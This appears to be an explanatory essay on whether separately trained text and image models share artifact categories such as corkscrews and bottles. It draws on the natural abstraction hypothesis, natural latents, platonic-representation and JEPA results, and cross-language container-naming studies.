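# Comparing Text and Image Models to Test Whether Artifact Categories Are Redundantly Encoded

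## Artifact categories, redundant encoding and the idea of the test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry (2004) defines artifacts as objects that someone has intentionally made for a certain purpose. Hammers, chairs and corkscrews are artifact categories. We typically group artifacts by the job people want them to do, even when they don't look much alike. A traditional corkscrew is a pointed metal helix on a handle, later designs add levers, and the waiter's version folds up like a pocket knife. They are all corkscrews because they are made to draw corks from bottles. Dogs and gold are the usual examples of natural kinds, groupings that most people take to exist regardless of what anybody wants.

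Suppose a learner has no use for corkscrews but has a great deal of data about a world with humans in it. Would it still group corkscrews together and separate them from drill bits and pocket knives? If not, the category depends on having human purposes, and there is little reason to expect other minds to share it. The answer matters to people who work on AI because much of what humans care about falls into categories like this one (cars, houses, chairs), and a system that categorized the world differently would be hard to instruct or check. The question is partly testable because some neural networks have processed only text and others only images, and both are fairly close to the learner described here.

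### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has given the optimistic answer its best-known general form. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary that drops most of the detail of a system and keeps what helps to predict the rest of the world. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict nearly all of its effects on anything outside the box. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the 2021 post that announced his project, Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims:

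- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can hold whatever information matters far away.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind end up learning and using roughly the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: those summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and speech.

The claims can fail separately. The world might allow several good summaries, with different minds choosing different ones, or minds might converge on summaries that people have no words for. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth allowed that human concepts sometimes miss the natural boundaries, but he meant the hypothesis to cover artifacts. His example of a physical abstraction was the water bottle beside him. About six numbers give its position and orientation, and the lid adds a few more, although the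 bottle contains something like a mole of particles (6 × 10²³).

One of his arguments for a short list of natural concepts is based on how children learn words. A one-megabyte image is eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a rule for the word "apple" has to give a yes or a no for each of them. Finding the right rule from labelled examples alone would take around 2^8,000,000 examples, but babies need only one or two. They must therefore already have a small set of candidate groupings before somebody points and says the word.

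This argument is persuasive for apples but has a gap for corkscrews. The child and the adult who points share a kitchen and a set of wants, and the short list could come from those.

### Why artifacts are the hard case

Whether we identify dogs by their genome, by their face and fur, or by the noises they make, we get much the same group. Human-compatibility looks safe for dogs because the human concept follows a cluster that would exist without the concept.

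It is less clear what the concept of a corkscrew follows. The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosophers Amie Thomasson and Simon Evnine hold versions of the view that a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if someone intended to make a thing of that kind and succeeded. On that view, membership depends on the maker's intention, which no measurement of the object reveals directly. Hilary Putnam and Hilary Kornblith have suggested instead that function can fix what an artifact word refers to, somewhat as atomic structure does for "gold". Function is closer to something a learner could observe, but it still depends on what people want from the thing.

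Physical form does not determine what counts as a corkscrew either. The corkscrew's design may derive from the gun worm, a spiral tool that men used from at least the early 1630s to pull unspent charges out of muskets. A learner that sorted by shape would group the gun worm with corkscrews, while one that sorted strictly by job would exclude it but include the device that drives a hollow spike through the cork and pushes it out with compressed gas. English speakers' use of the word "corkscrew" does not quite match either grouping.

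Wentworth gives the learner's values some role. In the comments under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he wrote that an alien who observed Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees, just as an alien who had never observed Earth would have none. He claims that the world determines which concepts are available, and a mind's values determine which of those it uses. The available concepts are roughly discrete, so a mind may use the tree concept or do without it, but there is no continuum of almost-tree concepts for it to use instead. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that concepts depend on tasks. Traditional Polynesian navigators and modern sailors cross the same sea, yet each group has had great trouble working out what the other's spatial concepts refer to.

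It is easier to separate the categories available in the world from the ones people choose to use for trees than for corkscrews, because the same human wants that lead people to form the concept of a corkscrew also lead them to make corkscrews.

### The redundancy reply

A defender of artifact categories can accept all of this and still deny that a learner must share the wants to notice their results.

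Hardly anyone designs a corkscrew from scratch. Makers copy what sold before, and the standard sizes of corks and bottle necks limit how much the copies vary, so most corkscrews are alike. People also use them in regular ways. They keep them in the drawer with the can opener, hold the bottle in one hand and the corkscrew in the other, and leave a hole in the cork. And they write about corkscrews in shop listings, patents, training manuals for waiters and stories. These regularities occur together because they all stem from the corkscrew's purpose. A learner whose only task is to predict such data does better with a single category for corkscrews than with a separate entry for every object, even if it has no use for a corkscrew itself. In the same way, an entomologist can group flowers by the insects that visit them without wanting nectar.

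This is what it means for a category to be redundantly encoded: a learner can recover the same information from each of several sources taken alone. The speed of a turning gear is a simple case, since any small patch of the gear is enough to work it out. (Wentworth and David Lorell have since built formal conditions on this idea, for a variable that accounts for why the parts of the data go together and that each part reveals by itself.)

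The argument depends on how many similar objects exist. If the Earth were destroyed and a single tree survived, Wentworth wrote in the same comments, much of that tree's DNA sequence would not help predict anything far away and would not be a natural abstraction. "Tree-like DNA sequence" is a natural abstraction only when there are many genetically similar trees. An inventor's one-off gadget is like the single tree, and mass-produced corkscrews are like the many similar ones. Wentworth gave the tree example while agreeing with a commenter who had suggested that even an unnatural concept can become natural once sufficiently influential agents use it, because distant events then come to depend on it. He has also pointed out that human choice doesn't make such clusters arbitrary. People who dislike the present division of vehicles into minivans and pickup trucks can change it only by building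 different vehicles, not by describing the existing ones differently.

The reply holds only if the learner has data about humans and some reason to model them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, sensibly distinguishes concepts that require such data from those that don't. It predicts that aliens with the same physics would arrive at arithmetic and approximate objects, and that aliens who also live at a similar scale would arrive at containers and tools. They would add chairs and money if they studied Earth or trained on human data. The post also warns that when similar learners under similar pressures reach the same concept, the agreement may be due to the learners and doesn't by itself show that the concept is a feature of the world.

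For a test, the defender's records have to be sorted by the channel through which a model could receive them. For a corkscrew the division is roughly this:

| Channel | What it carries well | What it carries poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | The helix, handle and levers; size next to a hand; the bottles, corks and glasses nearby; sometimes a moment of use | The name; the force and the turning motion; the maker's intention; why anyone wants the cork out |
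| Written text | The name; the purpose, often stated outright; the steps of use; substitutes, prices and complaints | The exact outline and the pitch of the helix; anything that writers find too obvious to mention |

Neither the text model nor the image model gets direct evidence of how artifacts are used, because texts only describe use and still photographs show only fragments of it. Both texts and photographs contain evidence that corkscrews go with bottles and corks. It is much less clear whether photographs also convey what a corkscrew is for, or only which objects appear with it, and much of the dispute depends on this question.

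### From an argument to an experiment

Wentworth originally planned to test the hypothesis by simulating a physical system in detail, computing which summaries of it matter at a distance, training various models on the system and checking whether they had learned those summaries. Computing the summaries by brute force is intractable, so much of his theoretical work went into finding another method.

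Almost two years after the project's announcement, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme and complained that it had still produced no major empirical tests, although testing had been the original reason for developing the theory. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained on images of handwritten digits. He said that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, and that he was not trying to build an impressive, defensible case at that stage. He added that the details he had yet to work out were exactly the ones where it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. That last point has held up well. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić, who leads a machine-learning laboratory there, says her team kept returning to the question of what the similarity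 scores between models meant. The complaint was still fair, because the difficulty of measurement is a reason to experiment carefully.

An experimenter can compare a text model with an image model to see whether two learners with different evidence arrived at the same summary of an object such as a corkscrew. This avoids having to compute the correct summary, which is intractable.

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, many millions of times. The kind of data, such as text, images or sound, is called the modality. A language model is usually trained to predict the next piece of a text. An image model may be trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture, or to give matching outputs for two crops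 of the same picture. Neither kind of task is defined in terms of corkscrews, so any grouping of corkscrews has to arise because it helps with the prediction.

What the experimenter compares is the network's internal encoding of its inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define a representation as a function *f* that assigns a vector, a list of *n* numbers, to each input. The vectors of two models can't be matched entry by entry, since they may differ in length and the twelfth number in one has nothing to do with the twelfth number in the other. Similarities within each model can be compared, though. For inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ the similarity is the inner product

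K(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩,

which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. To cross modalities, the experimenter takes photographs with captions, gives the photographs to the image model and the captions to the language model, and compares the two tables of similarities. If the language model puts a caption about a corkscrew close to one about a bottle opener, while the image model puts the corresponding photograph closer to a drill bit, the models disagree about corkscrews.

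Wentworth rejected a commenter's proposal to test his hypothesis by asking models questions, because the hypothesis concerns internal structures, and two systems with very different internal structures can give identical predictions.

The value of the comparison depends on what the models were trained on. A text-only model has learned from writing alone, and a strictly vision-only model has learned from images without labels or captions. A model trained to sort photographs under human category names is not vision-only in this sense, because the labels supply categories such as "corkscrew". Jointly trained models learn from both text and images. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with their captions, and commercial systems such as Google's Gemini handle text and images together. Agreement between CLIP and a language model is weak evidence of redundancy, because CLIP could have learned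 the category from the captions.

### Why agreement looks like a test of redundancy

According to the platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues treat images and texts as projections of the same world and expect representations to become more alike as models grow and train on more varied data and tasks. Their 2024 evidence came from captioned Wikipedia images, on which the representations of better language models matched those of vision models more closely.

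Wentworth's hypothesis is about concepts and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is about distances between data points, but the two are closely related, and the Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page lists the platonic paper among the outputs of the natural abstractions agenda. The closest connection with redundancy is in a limitation that Huh and colleagues discuss. Their mathematical argument strictly requires each modality to preserve everything about the underlying events, and real modalities don't. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". So they suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by the two inputs limits how closely the representations can agree. On this version, if the category of corkscrews exists only in what people write, a vision-only model can't recover it, however large it gets, and the two models should represent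 corkscrews differently. If photographs and text both carry the category, each model can find it alone, and their representations can match.

If two models agree on a category and nothing has leaked between them, both text and images must contain information about it. Disagreement is much weaker evidence that a category isn't redundantly encoded, because the category could be present in photographs but too hard for present vision models to extract. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. An encrypted library, for example, contains everything in the original, but a model trained on it would learn nothing about corkscrews.

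Agreement between the models is also imperfect evidence, because humans both took the photographs and wrote the text. *An Ontology of Representations* raises this objection to both hypotheses, arguing that current systems converge on the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories.

Two papers from November 2026 give recent evidence on the general hypothesis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models still align better with vision models, provided the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement across modalities remains well below agreement within one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison to how internal vectors affect a model's output, and finds that language and vision models approximately match there too after one set of vectors is rotated onto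 the other. A general trend like this is not enough to show that the models align on artifacts. An overall score averages over everything in the images, so it could be fairly high because the models represent dogs, beaches and football matches similarly, even if their representations of nearly every kitchen tool differ.

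## What redundancy predicts about separately trained models

Even if photographs and text each carry enough information to identify a corkscrew, a text model and an image model may not represent corkscrews alike. Redundancy is a property of the data, but agreement between the models also depends on how training leads each one to use that data.

### The natural latent conditions

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes redundancy one of two conditions on a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its data but does not observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the data and Λ the latent variable.

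- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing about one part from the other.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. A standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other.

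Interesting cases are usually approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing X₁. It is zero if X₁ determines Λ, and one bit if Λ remains as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Redundancy holds to within ε_red if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε_red. Mediation holds to within ε_med if X₁ and X₂ share at most ε_med bits of information beyond what Λ accounts for.

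Their basic theorem connects two variables that may be different. If Λ mediates between the parts, and each part alone reveals some variable Λ′, then Λ approximately determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Any information that both parts share has to pass through the mediator, and this includes Λ′. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. Given one batch of flips, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the other batch's majority side, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

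The translatability theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same data. They agree on the probability of every possible pair of values of X₁ and X₂, a condition called agreement on observables. Each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but the two may look nothing alike. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half follows from the basic theorem. For the "only if" half, they point out that Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, or X₂, because either one trivially mediates. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

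### Two models without common observables

Unlike Alice and Bob, a text model and an image model don't assign probabilities to any of the same observations, because one models text and the other models images. The approximation bounds cover errors in mediation and redundancy, but not a failure to agree on the observables.

Part of the theory still applies if we treat a caption T and a photograph I of the same object as two parts of one joint distribution. A category C is redundant if either the caption or the photograph alone is enough to determine it. It mediates if it accounts for everything the caption and the photograph have in common. A category alone will usually fail to mediate, since captions and photographs also share colours, brands and settings, but the basic theorem doesn't require it to. If the category is redundant, any variable that accounts for the whole dependence between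 captions and photographs must determine the category.

The translatability guarantee doesn't apply to separately trained models, because it requires two agents who both know the joint distribution of texts and images. The text model's training data reflect only the distribution of texts, and the image model's only the distribution of images. Someone could know both distributions perfectly and still not know which captions go with which photographs.

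Applying the basic theorem within each channel restores some of the guarantee. Let X₁ be the opening of a product description and X₂ the rest of it. If a language model predicts the rest as well as the opening allows, its internal state after the opening mediates between the two. If either part alone is also enough to tell that the product is a corkscrew, the internal state must determine the category. The same reasoning applies to an image model that fills in hidden patches of a picture, with the visible and hidden patches as the two parts.

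If an artifact category is redundantly encoded within text, a good text model should contain it, and the same goes for images and a good image model. Redundancy across text and images makes it the same category in both models. This is a decent argument, but it treats the models as perfect predictors, and a model's representations could determine the category in a way too complicated for anyone to decode. The argument also implies nothing about how far apart the models place different objects.

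### Corkscrews and bottle openers in numbers

Suppose a collection is half corkscrews and half bottle openers, so an object's category carries one bit of information. Each channel gives only a guess at the category. The guess from text is right 95% of the time, the guess from images is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

For a verdict that is wrong with probability *q*, the remaining uncertainty is

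h(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

This leaves h(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the category after the text and h(0.10) ≈ 0.47 bits after the image. The two verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. They differ with probability 0.14, so the channels share 1 − h(0.14) ≈ 0.42 bits. That is less than either carries about the category (0.71 bits for text and 0.53 for images), because each channel's errors weaken the correlation between the verdicts.

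Now suppose images identify the category only 60% of the time, perhaps because the photographs are small and the objects mostly closed.

| | Images right 90% of the time | Images right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left after the text | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Uncertainty left after the image | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| How often the verdicts match | 86% | 59% |
| Information the channels share | 0.42 bits | 0.02 bits |

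The text is as informative as before, but almost none of the redundancy remains. A text model could have an excellent corkscrew category while an image model had no usable one, and both would represent their data correctly.

The errors in this example are independent, so mediation holds exactly and ε_med is zero. The guarantee is still weak, because with ε_red at 0.47, a mediator can leave up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about a one-bit category under the theorem. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the limit to 0.29 + 0.47 ≈ 0.76 bits, which is still much higher than the 0.12 for the coin. At 60% accuracy, the limit exceeds one bit and rules out nothing. A category can therefore be far from redundant in the strict sense even when a classifier predicts it with accuracy that sounds high.

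More evidence per object helps a great deal if it is independent. Five photographs of each object, each right 90% of the time, reduce the uncertainty left by images from 0.47 bits to about 0.04. If each were right only 60% of the time, it would take well over a hundred to do as well. But a second photograph often has the same problem as the first, and text and images can be wrong together. A waiter's corkscrew usually has a notch for lifting bottle caps, so writers may call it a corkscrew or a bottle opener, and an image model may group it with either. Shared errors like these would make the verdicts match more often without making text or images more informative about the category.

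### Recoverability, prominence and shared arrangement

Three claims about a category are easy to run together.

Recoverability means some decoder can predict the category from a channel alone, or from the vectors of a model trained on that channel. Prominence means the category accounts for a large share of the differences between a model's vectors. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) measures it as the proportion of variance in the vectors explained by the feature's value alone. Shared arrangement means two models place the same objects at similar relative distances. Redundancy is a claim about recoverability from the channels, but most agreement scores measure shared arrangement.

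Two models can encode a category with perfect redundancy even when their representations barely agree overall. Suppose a text model gives every object two numbers, +1 or −1 for corkscrew or bottle opener and +3 or −3 for expensive or cheap. An image model gives the same first number, but its second is +3 or −3 for steel or wood. Category, price and material are unrelated and evenly split. The first number identifies the category without error in either model, yet category explains only a tenth of the variance in each, 1/(1 + 9). Across pairs of objects, the correlation between the models' tables of inner products is 1/82, or about 0.01.

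The correlation can also be high when neither model has any information that separates corkscrews from bottle openers. Suppose each model uses +3 or −3 for whether a tool belongs in a kitchen or a garage, and +1 or −1 for something found only in its own channel, such as the writer's tone in text or the lighting in images. The correlation is then 81/82, or about 0.99.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output an easy feature of its input (a linear function) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). It output both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature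 in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the variance over more dimensions.

Lampinen and colleagues compared whole networks by how far apart each one placed different inputs. Some networks that had learned only hard tasks were less similar to others trained on the same tasks than to networks trained on easier tasks, which could not do the hard tasks at all. This kind of comparison can therefore show low similarity between networks that share an ability and higher similarity between networks that don't.

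An object's purpose could well be a hard feature for an image model and an easy one for a text model, since writers often state it outright. If so, a low score on corkscrews might mean only that the image model gives their purpose little variance. High scores, on the other hand, can overstate agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that image and text models agree on broad categories but organize the items within them differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap. Two models could therefore agree well on kitchen tools as a group and still disagree about corkscrews and bottle openers.

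*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) relates overall similarity scores to how closely the best linear readouts from two systems agree, averaged over many possible targets. Distinguishing corkscrews from bottle openers is only one of those targets.

### Why training might produce a shared arrangement

Since redundancy doesn't imply a shared arrangement, anyone who expects one needs a further argument about training. Huh and colleagues gave one for learners that distinguish observations which occur close together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* becomes, up to a constant,

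log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ],

which is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one caption and exactly one photograph, the captions occur together exactly as often as the photographs do, and both learners arrive at the same table. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues worked out a layout of colours from how often colours occur together in images, and another from language models. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

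*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a theorem for a family of training methods in practical use. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give the two members of each training pair similar vectors, while a second term in the objective stops it from giving every input the same vector.

The proof starts from a world with a finite number of states. Each modality renders a state as an observation, and no two states look the same in any modality. The trainer's choice of pairs links some states to others. Because the renderings are one-to-one, a function that assigns vectors to captions also assigns vectors to states, and therefore to photographs. If the text pairs and the image pairs link the same states equally often, the two training problems differ only in how the states are labeled, so the two models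 have the same best solutions.

Two models with the same set of best solutions might still settle on different ones, so the next step concerns uniqueness. The states can be treated as the nodes of a graph, with a stronger edge between two states the more often they form a pair. Suppose the objective minimizes the squared distance within pairs and requires the *k* coordinates of the vectors to be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. The best coordinates are the *k* leading eigenvectors of the normalized graph, leaving out the constant one. These are the patterns of values that change least along strong edges. They are unique up to a rotation (reflections included) as long as the *k*-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next. A rotation changes no distance or inner product, so the two models have identical similarity tables.

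A world of four equally likely scenes shows how the training pairs determine what a model learns: a steel corkscrew, a wooden corkscrew, a steel bottle opener and a wooden bottle opener. Suppose each scene is paired with one from the same category 90% of the time. The leading eigenvector is then +1 for corkscrews and −1 for bottle openers, with eigenvalue 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A text model and an image model that each learn one number from such pairs will both learn the category. But if the image pairs keep the material the same 90% of the time and ignore the category, the image model learns to separate steel from wood. The two models then learn nothing in common, even though the category is completely redundant because captions and photographs each identify every scene perfectly.

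Balestriero and LeCun's second theorem covers such mismatches. Let K₁ and K₂ be the normalized graphs of the two modalities and δ the gap between the *k*-th eigenvalue and the next one in K₂. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two models' vectors is at most

(2√2 / δ) · √*k* · ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where ‖K₁ − K₂‖ is the largest factor by which the difference between the graphs can stretch a vector. In the four-scene world the limit is about 2.83 and the actual distance 1.41, which is the distance between two unrelated solutions. A similar argument suggests that patterns with large gaps around them are safe from small mismatches, whereas patterns near the end of the spectrum need not match at all. The difference between tools and animals is presumably of the safe sort. Corkscrew against bottle opener may not be.

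### Detail that belongs to one modality

The same scene can be captioned and photographed in many ways. Balestriero and LeCun use the term "nuisance" for these differences, such as a writer's choice of words or the camera angle. An image model can't match a writer's choice of words, so any part of the text vectors that encodes wording doesn't help them agree with the image vectors.

How much capacity a model wastes again depends on the pairs. In "good views", a pair is two observations of one scene, such as two people's captions for the same photograph. The writers chose their words separately, so only the scene connects the captions. In "bad views", a pair is two altered copies of one observation, such as two fragments of one caption or two crops of one photograph. The caption fragments share the writer's wording, so the model reduces its error by encoding that wording. If the fragments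 preserve wording more reliably than they preserve the *k*-th most important fact about the scene, the model uses at least one of its *k* dimensions to encode wording.

If the scene explains a fraction ρ of one model's vectors, the mean squared distance to any model of another modality is at least 2*k*(1 − ρ), against 2*k* for unrelated models. Balestriero and LeCun measured ρ on photographs with five captions each, for *k* = 32. It was .804 for a text model trained on good views, .655 for one trained on bad views, and .608 for one trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The lower limits are therefore 12.6, 22.1 and 25.1, and the measured distances to a vision model were 33.5, 39.4 and 40.3. The distances are in the predicted order, but they are far above the limits, especially for good views, so wording accounts for only part of the disagreement.

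For ordinary language models, the theory gives more reason to expect artifact categories to be recoverable than to expect separately trained models to share an arrangement of objects. Balestriero and LeCun showed that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA whose pairs are the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author and a style. They acknowledge that extending the nuisance result to language models is heuristic, but another part of their result is exact. Even an ideal next-token predictor's vectors are unique only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Such a map leaves a category as recoverable by a linear decoder as before, but it can completely change which objects are neighbours.

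### How well the prediction did

Balestriero and LeCun trained text models on the captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs, five per photograph, and separately trained an image model on the photographs. They then compared each text model with the image model on 1,000 new caption-photograph pairs, measuring the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. This share was .062 for good views, .047 for bad views and .042 for next-token prediction, with chance at .010.

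A larger experiment used texts attached to 940 million web images and compared the results with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or captions. The benchmark was Huh and colleagues' set of 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. A good-view text model with 109 million parameters scored .184. Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 660 times as many parameters, scored .154, the best result among the language models tested. Next-token prediction with the same small network on the same texts reached .111, and bad views reached .088. Training on good views was also much faster, reaching .109 after 21.6 million samples, whereas next-token prediction needed 900 million to reach .111.

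The margin over the largest language models is less secure than the effect of the views. The .184 is an average of three runs. A fourth run, with twice the weight on the term that keeps vectors apart, scored .121, and Balestriero and LeCun fixed the weight for their later runs after seeing that result. All four runs together average .168. The theorem's conditions don't hold exactly in any of the experiments, since the image models mostly learned from crops and the term that keeps vectors apart took a different form in training than in the uniqueness proof. Even at .184, the two models share on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether their top score of about .16 reflects strong alignment plus noise or large remaining differences.

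### Whether caption pairs bring in image information

The good-view text model never processes images, but its training depends on knowing which texts describe the same image. Someone had to look at each image, or at least attach the texts to it. This matters more for a test of redundancy than how high the model scores, because the test requires a text model that has learned from text alone.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the gain comes from the training objective, not from this extra information. As a control, they trained a next-token model on pairs of captions for the same photograph, joined into one sequence. Its score rose from .042 to .043 with their own image model and from .122 to .132 with DINOv2, while the good-view model scored .232 with DINOv2. Next-token prediction therefore benefits little from the grouping. The control doesn't show that the good-view model also benefits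 little, and that model is designed to learn what grouped captions have in common.

The web texts raise a stronger concern. Two of the three texts for each image came from LLaVA, a system that writes captions by processing the image, and its vision component is one of the CLIP models that learned from images and captions together. Balestriero and LeCun tested how much this contributes, using the texts of 2.24 million images:

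| Texts for each image | Views | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text and two LLaVA captions | Good | .107 |
| Original web text and a paraphrase by a text-only language model | Good | .060 |
| Original web text alone | Bad | .055 |

Without an image captioner, most of the advantage on this benchmark disappears. The comparison is somewhat unfair to good views, since a paraphrase rewords one text rather than describing the scene a second time, and it keeps much that is peculiar to the original. Paraphrases helped more clearly in finding the right Flickr caption for a photograph, where 23% of first choices were correct, against 18% with bad views. Balestriero and LeCun say that the comparisons with large language models rely on the captioner's texts. Their comparisons between kinds of views don't, because every model in those received the same texts.

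Caption pairs carry image information into text training through the grouping itself and, for the web data, through the wording too. The .184 is good evidence that pairs shape agreement, but weak evidence that writing alone contains the arrangement that a vision model learns. Pairs need especially careful selection for artifacts, because a trainer who paired any two descriptions of corkscrews would be supplying the category outright. Pairing texts by photograph gives similar but weaker help, because it marks which descriptions apply to one visible object. Pairing different customers' reviews of one product would avoid photographs, although a shop's catalogue is also a human grouping of objects.

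## Choosing artifact categories and comparison objects

To test whether photographs and text both encode the category "bottle", an experimenter first needs a list of bottles. The list can be based on at least four criteria: what people call the objects, what people use them for, their physical form, or how similar people judge them overall. For everyday objects, the four resulting lists overlap a great deal, but they differ often enough to change the result of a test.

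Whether a model appears to encode an artifact category can depend on how the category is defined. English speakers call both a baby's bottle and a wine bottle a "bottle", but Argentinians call the first a *mamadera* and the second a *botella*. By use, the baby's bottle belongs with a toddler's spouted cup, and the wine bottle with a carton of wine. By form, the wine bottle belongs with a tall bottle of olive oil. An English text model might place the baby's bottle close to the wine bottle, while an image model places it close to the spouted cup. With the same models and data, the image model fails to capture the category if it is defined as the things English speakers call "bottle", but the text model fails if it is defined as the things used to give drinks to small children.

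| Basis of the grouping | How an experimenter gets it | What recovering it from one channel would show |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ask speakers to name each object | The channel reflects the boundaries of one language's words |
| Function | Ask people to sort the objects by use | The channel carries evidence of purpose, or of something that goes with purpose |
| Form | Measure shape and material, or ask people to sort by appearance | The channel carries physical detail, which is a real achievement only for text |
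| Overall similarity | Collect judgments of how alike the objects are | The channel preserves the arrangement that people perceive |

Names are the easiest of these to collect and the riskiest to rely on. The name is itself part of the text channel, so a text model can recover groupings based on names with almost no other information. For example, it might group "baby bottle" with "wine bottle" only because they share a word.

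### Sixty containers in three languages

Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999), in *Knowing versus Naming*, measured how far the names people give objects can differ from their judgments of similarity. Speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinian Spanish named 60 household containers shown in photographs, and sorted the photographs into piles by physical similarity, by function and by overall similarity. For each language, the researchers took an object's most frequent name as its category.

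| Language | Number of names | Objects under each name |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | jar 19, bottle 16, container 15, can 5, jug 3, tube 1, box 1 |
| Chinese | 5 | *ping* 40, *guan* 10, *tong* 5, *he* 4, and a second *guan* with a different tone 1 |
| Spanish | 15 | *frasco* 28, *envase* 6, *bidón* 6, *aerosol* 3, *botella* 3, and ten other names covering 14 |

The languages differ in more than how finely they divide the containers. Only three objects were *botellas*, so at least 13 of the 16 English bottles had another name in Spanish. *Ping* covered 40 objects, five more than "bottle" and "jar" combined, so at least five of them had some other name in English. Two containers picked at random from the 60 have the same name 48% of the time in Chinese, compared with 23% in English and 24% in Spanish.

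The three groups agreed much more in their similarity judgments than in their names for the containers. Only some of the containers formed clusters based on these judgments. Others fell between clusters, where speakers of different languages might group the same object with different neighbours.

If speakers of three languages see roughly the same arrangement of containers, then photographs and text could plausibly both record that arrangement. The redundancy argument is much weaker for the exact boundary of "bottle", because people who live with very similar objects draw it in different places. The result shows that the arrangement holds across different vocabularies, but not that a learner without human purposes would find it, since all the participants store food and pour drinks.

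Seats are a simpler example. English speakers separate seating for one person (*chair*) from seating for several (*sofa*), while Chinese speakers separate hard seating (*yizi*) from upholstered seating (*safa*), however many people it holds. An upholstered armchair is therefore a chair in English and a *safa* in Chinese. Width and upholstery are both easy to see in a photograph, so an image model could probably recover either division. If the model passed a test of only the English division, an experimenter might conclude that any learner would find the category "chair". Scoring the same photographs against the Chinese division would guard against this. Equal success on both would mean that photographs show both features but don't determine which one to use for sorting seats, much as Wentworth's account of available and chosen concepts suggests.

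Category boundaries sometimes have little to do with the objects themselves. *The semantics and morphology of household container names in Icelandic and Dutch* reports a naming experiment in which the Dutch diminutive ending *-(t)je* favoured a division between small containers and all others. Icelandic speakers don't use a diminutive for containers, and their names favoured a division between large containers and the rest. There is little reason to expect an image model to encode a boundary that depends on a Dutch suffix.

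### How well artifact words line up across languages

None of this is unique to artifacts. Malt and Majid point out in *How thought is mapped into words* that languages also differ in how they divide up plants, animals, colours, body parts and drinking vessels. An experimenter who found that "bottle" has unstable boundaries, but didn't test other kinds of words, could easily attribute to human purposes something that happens to words in general.

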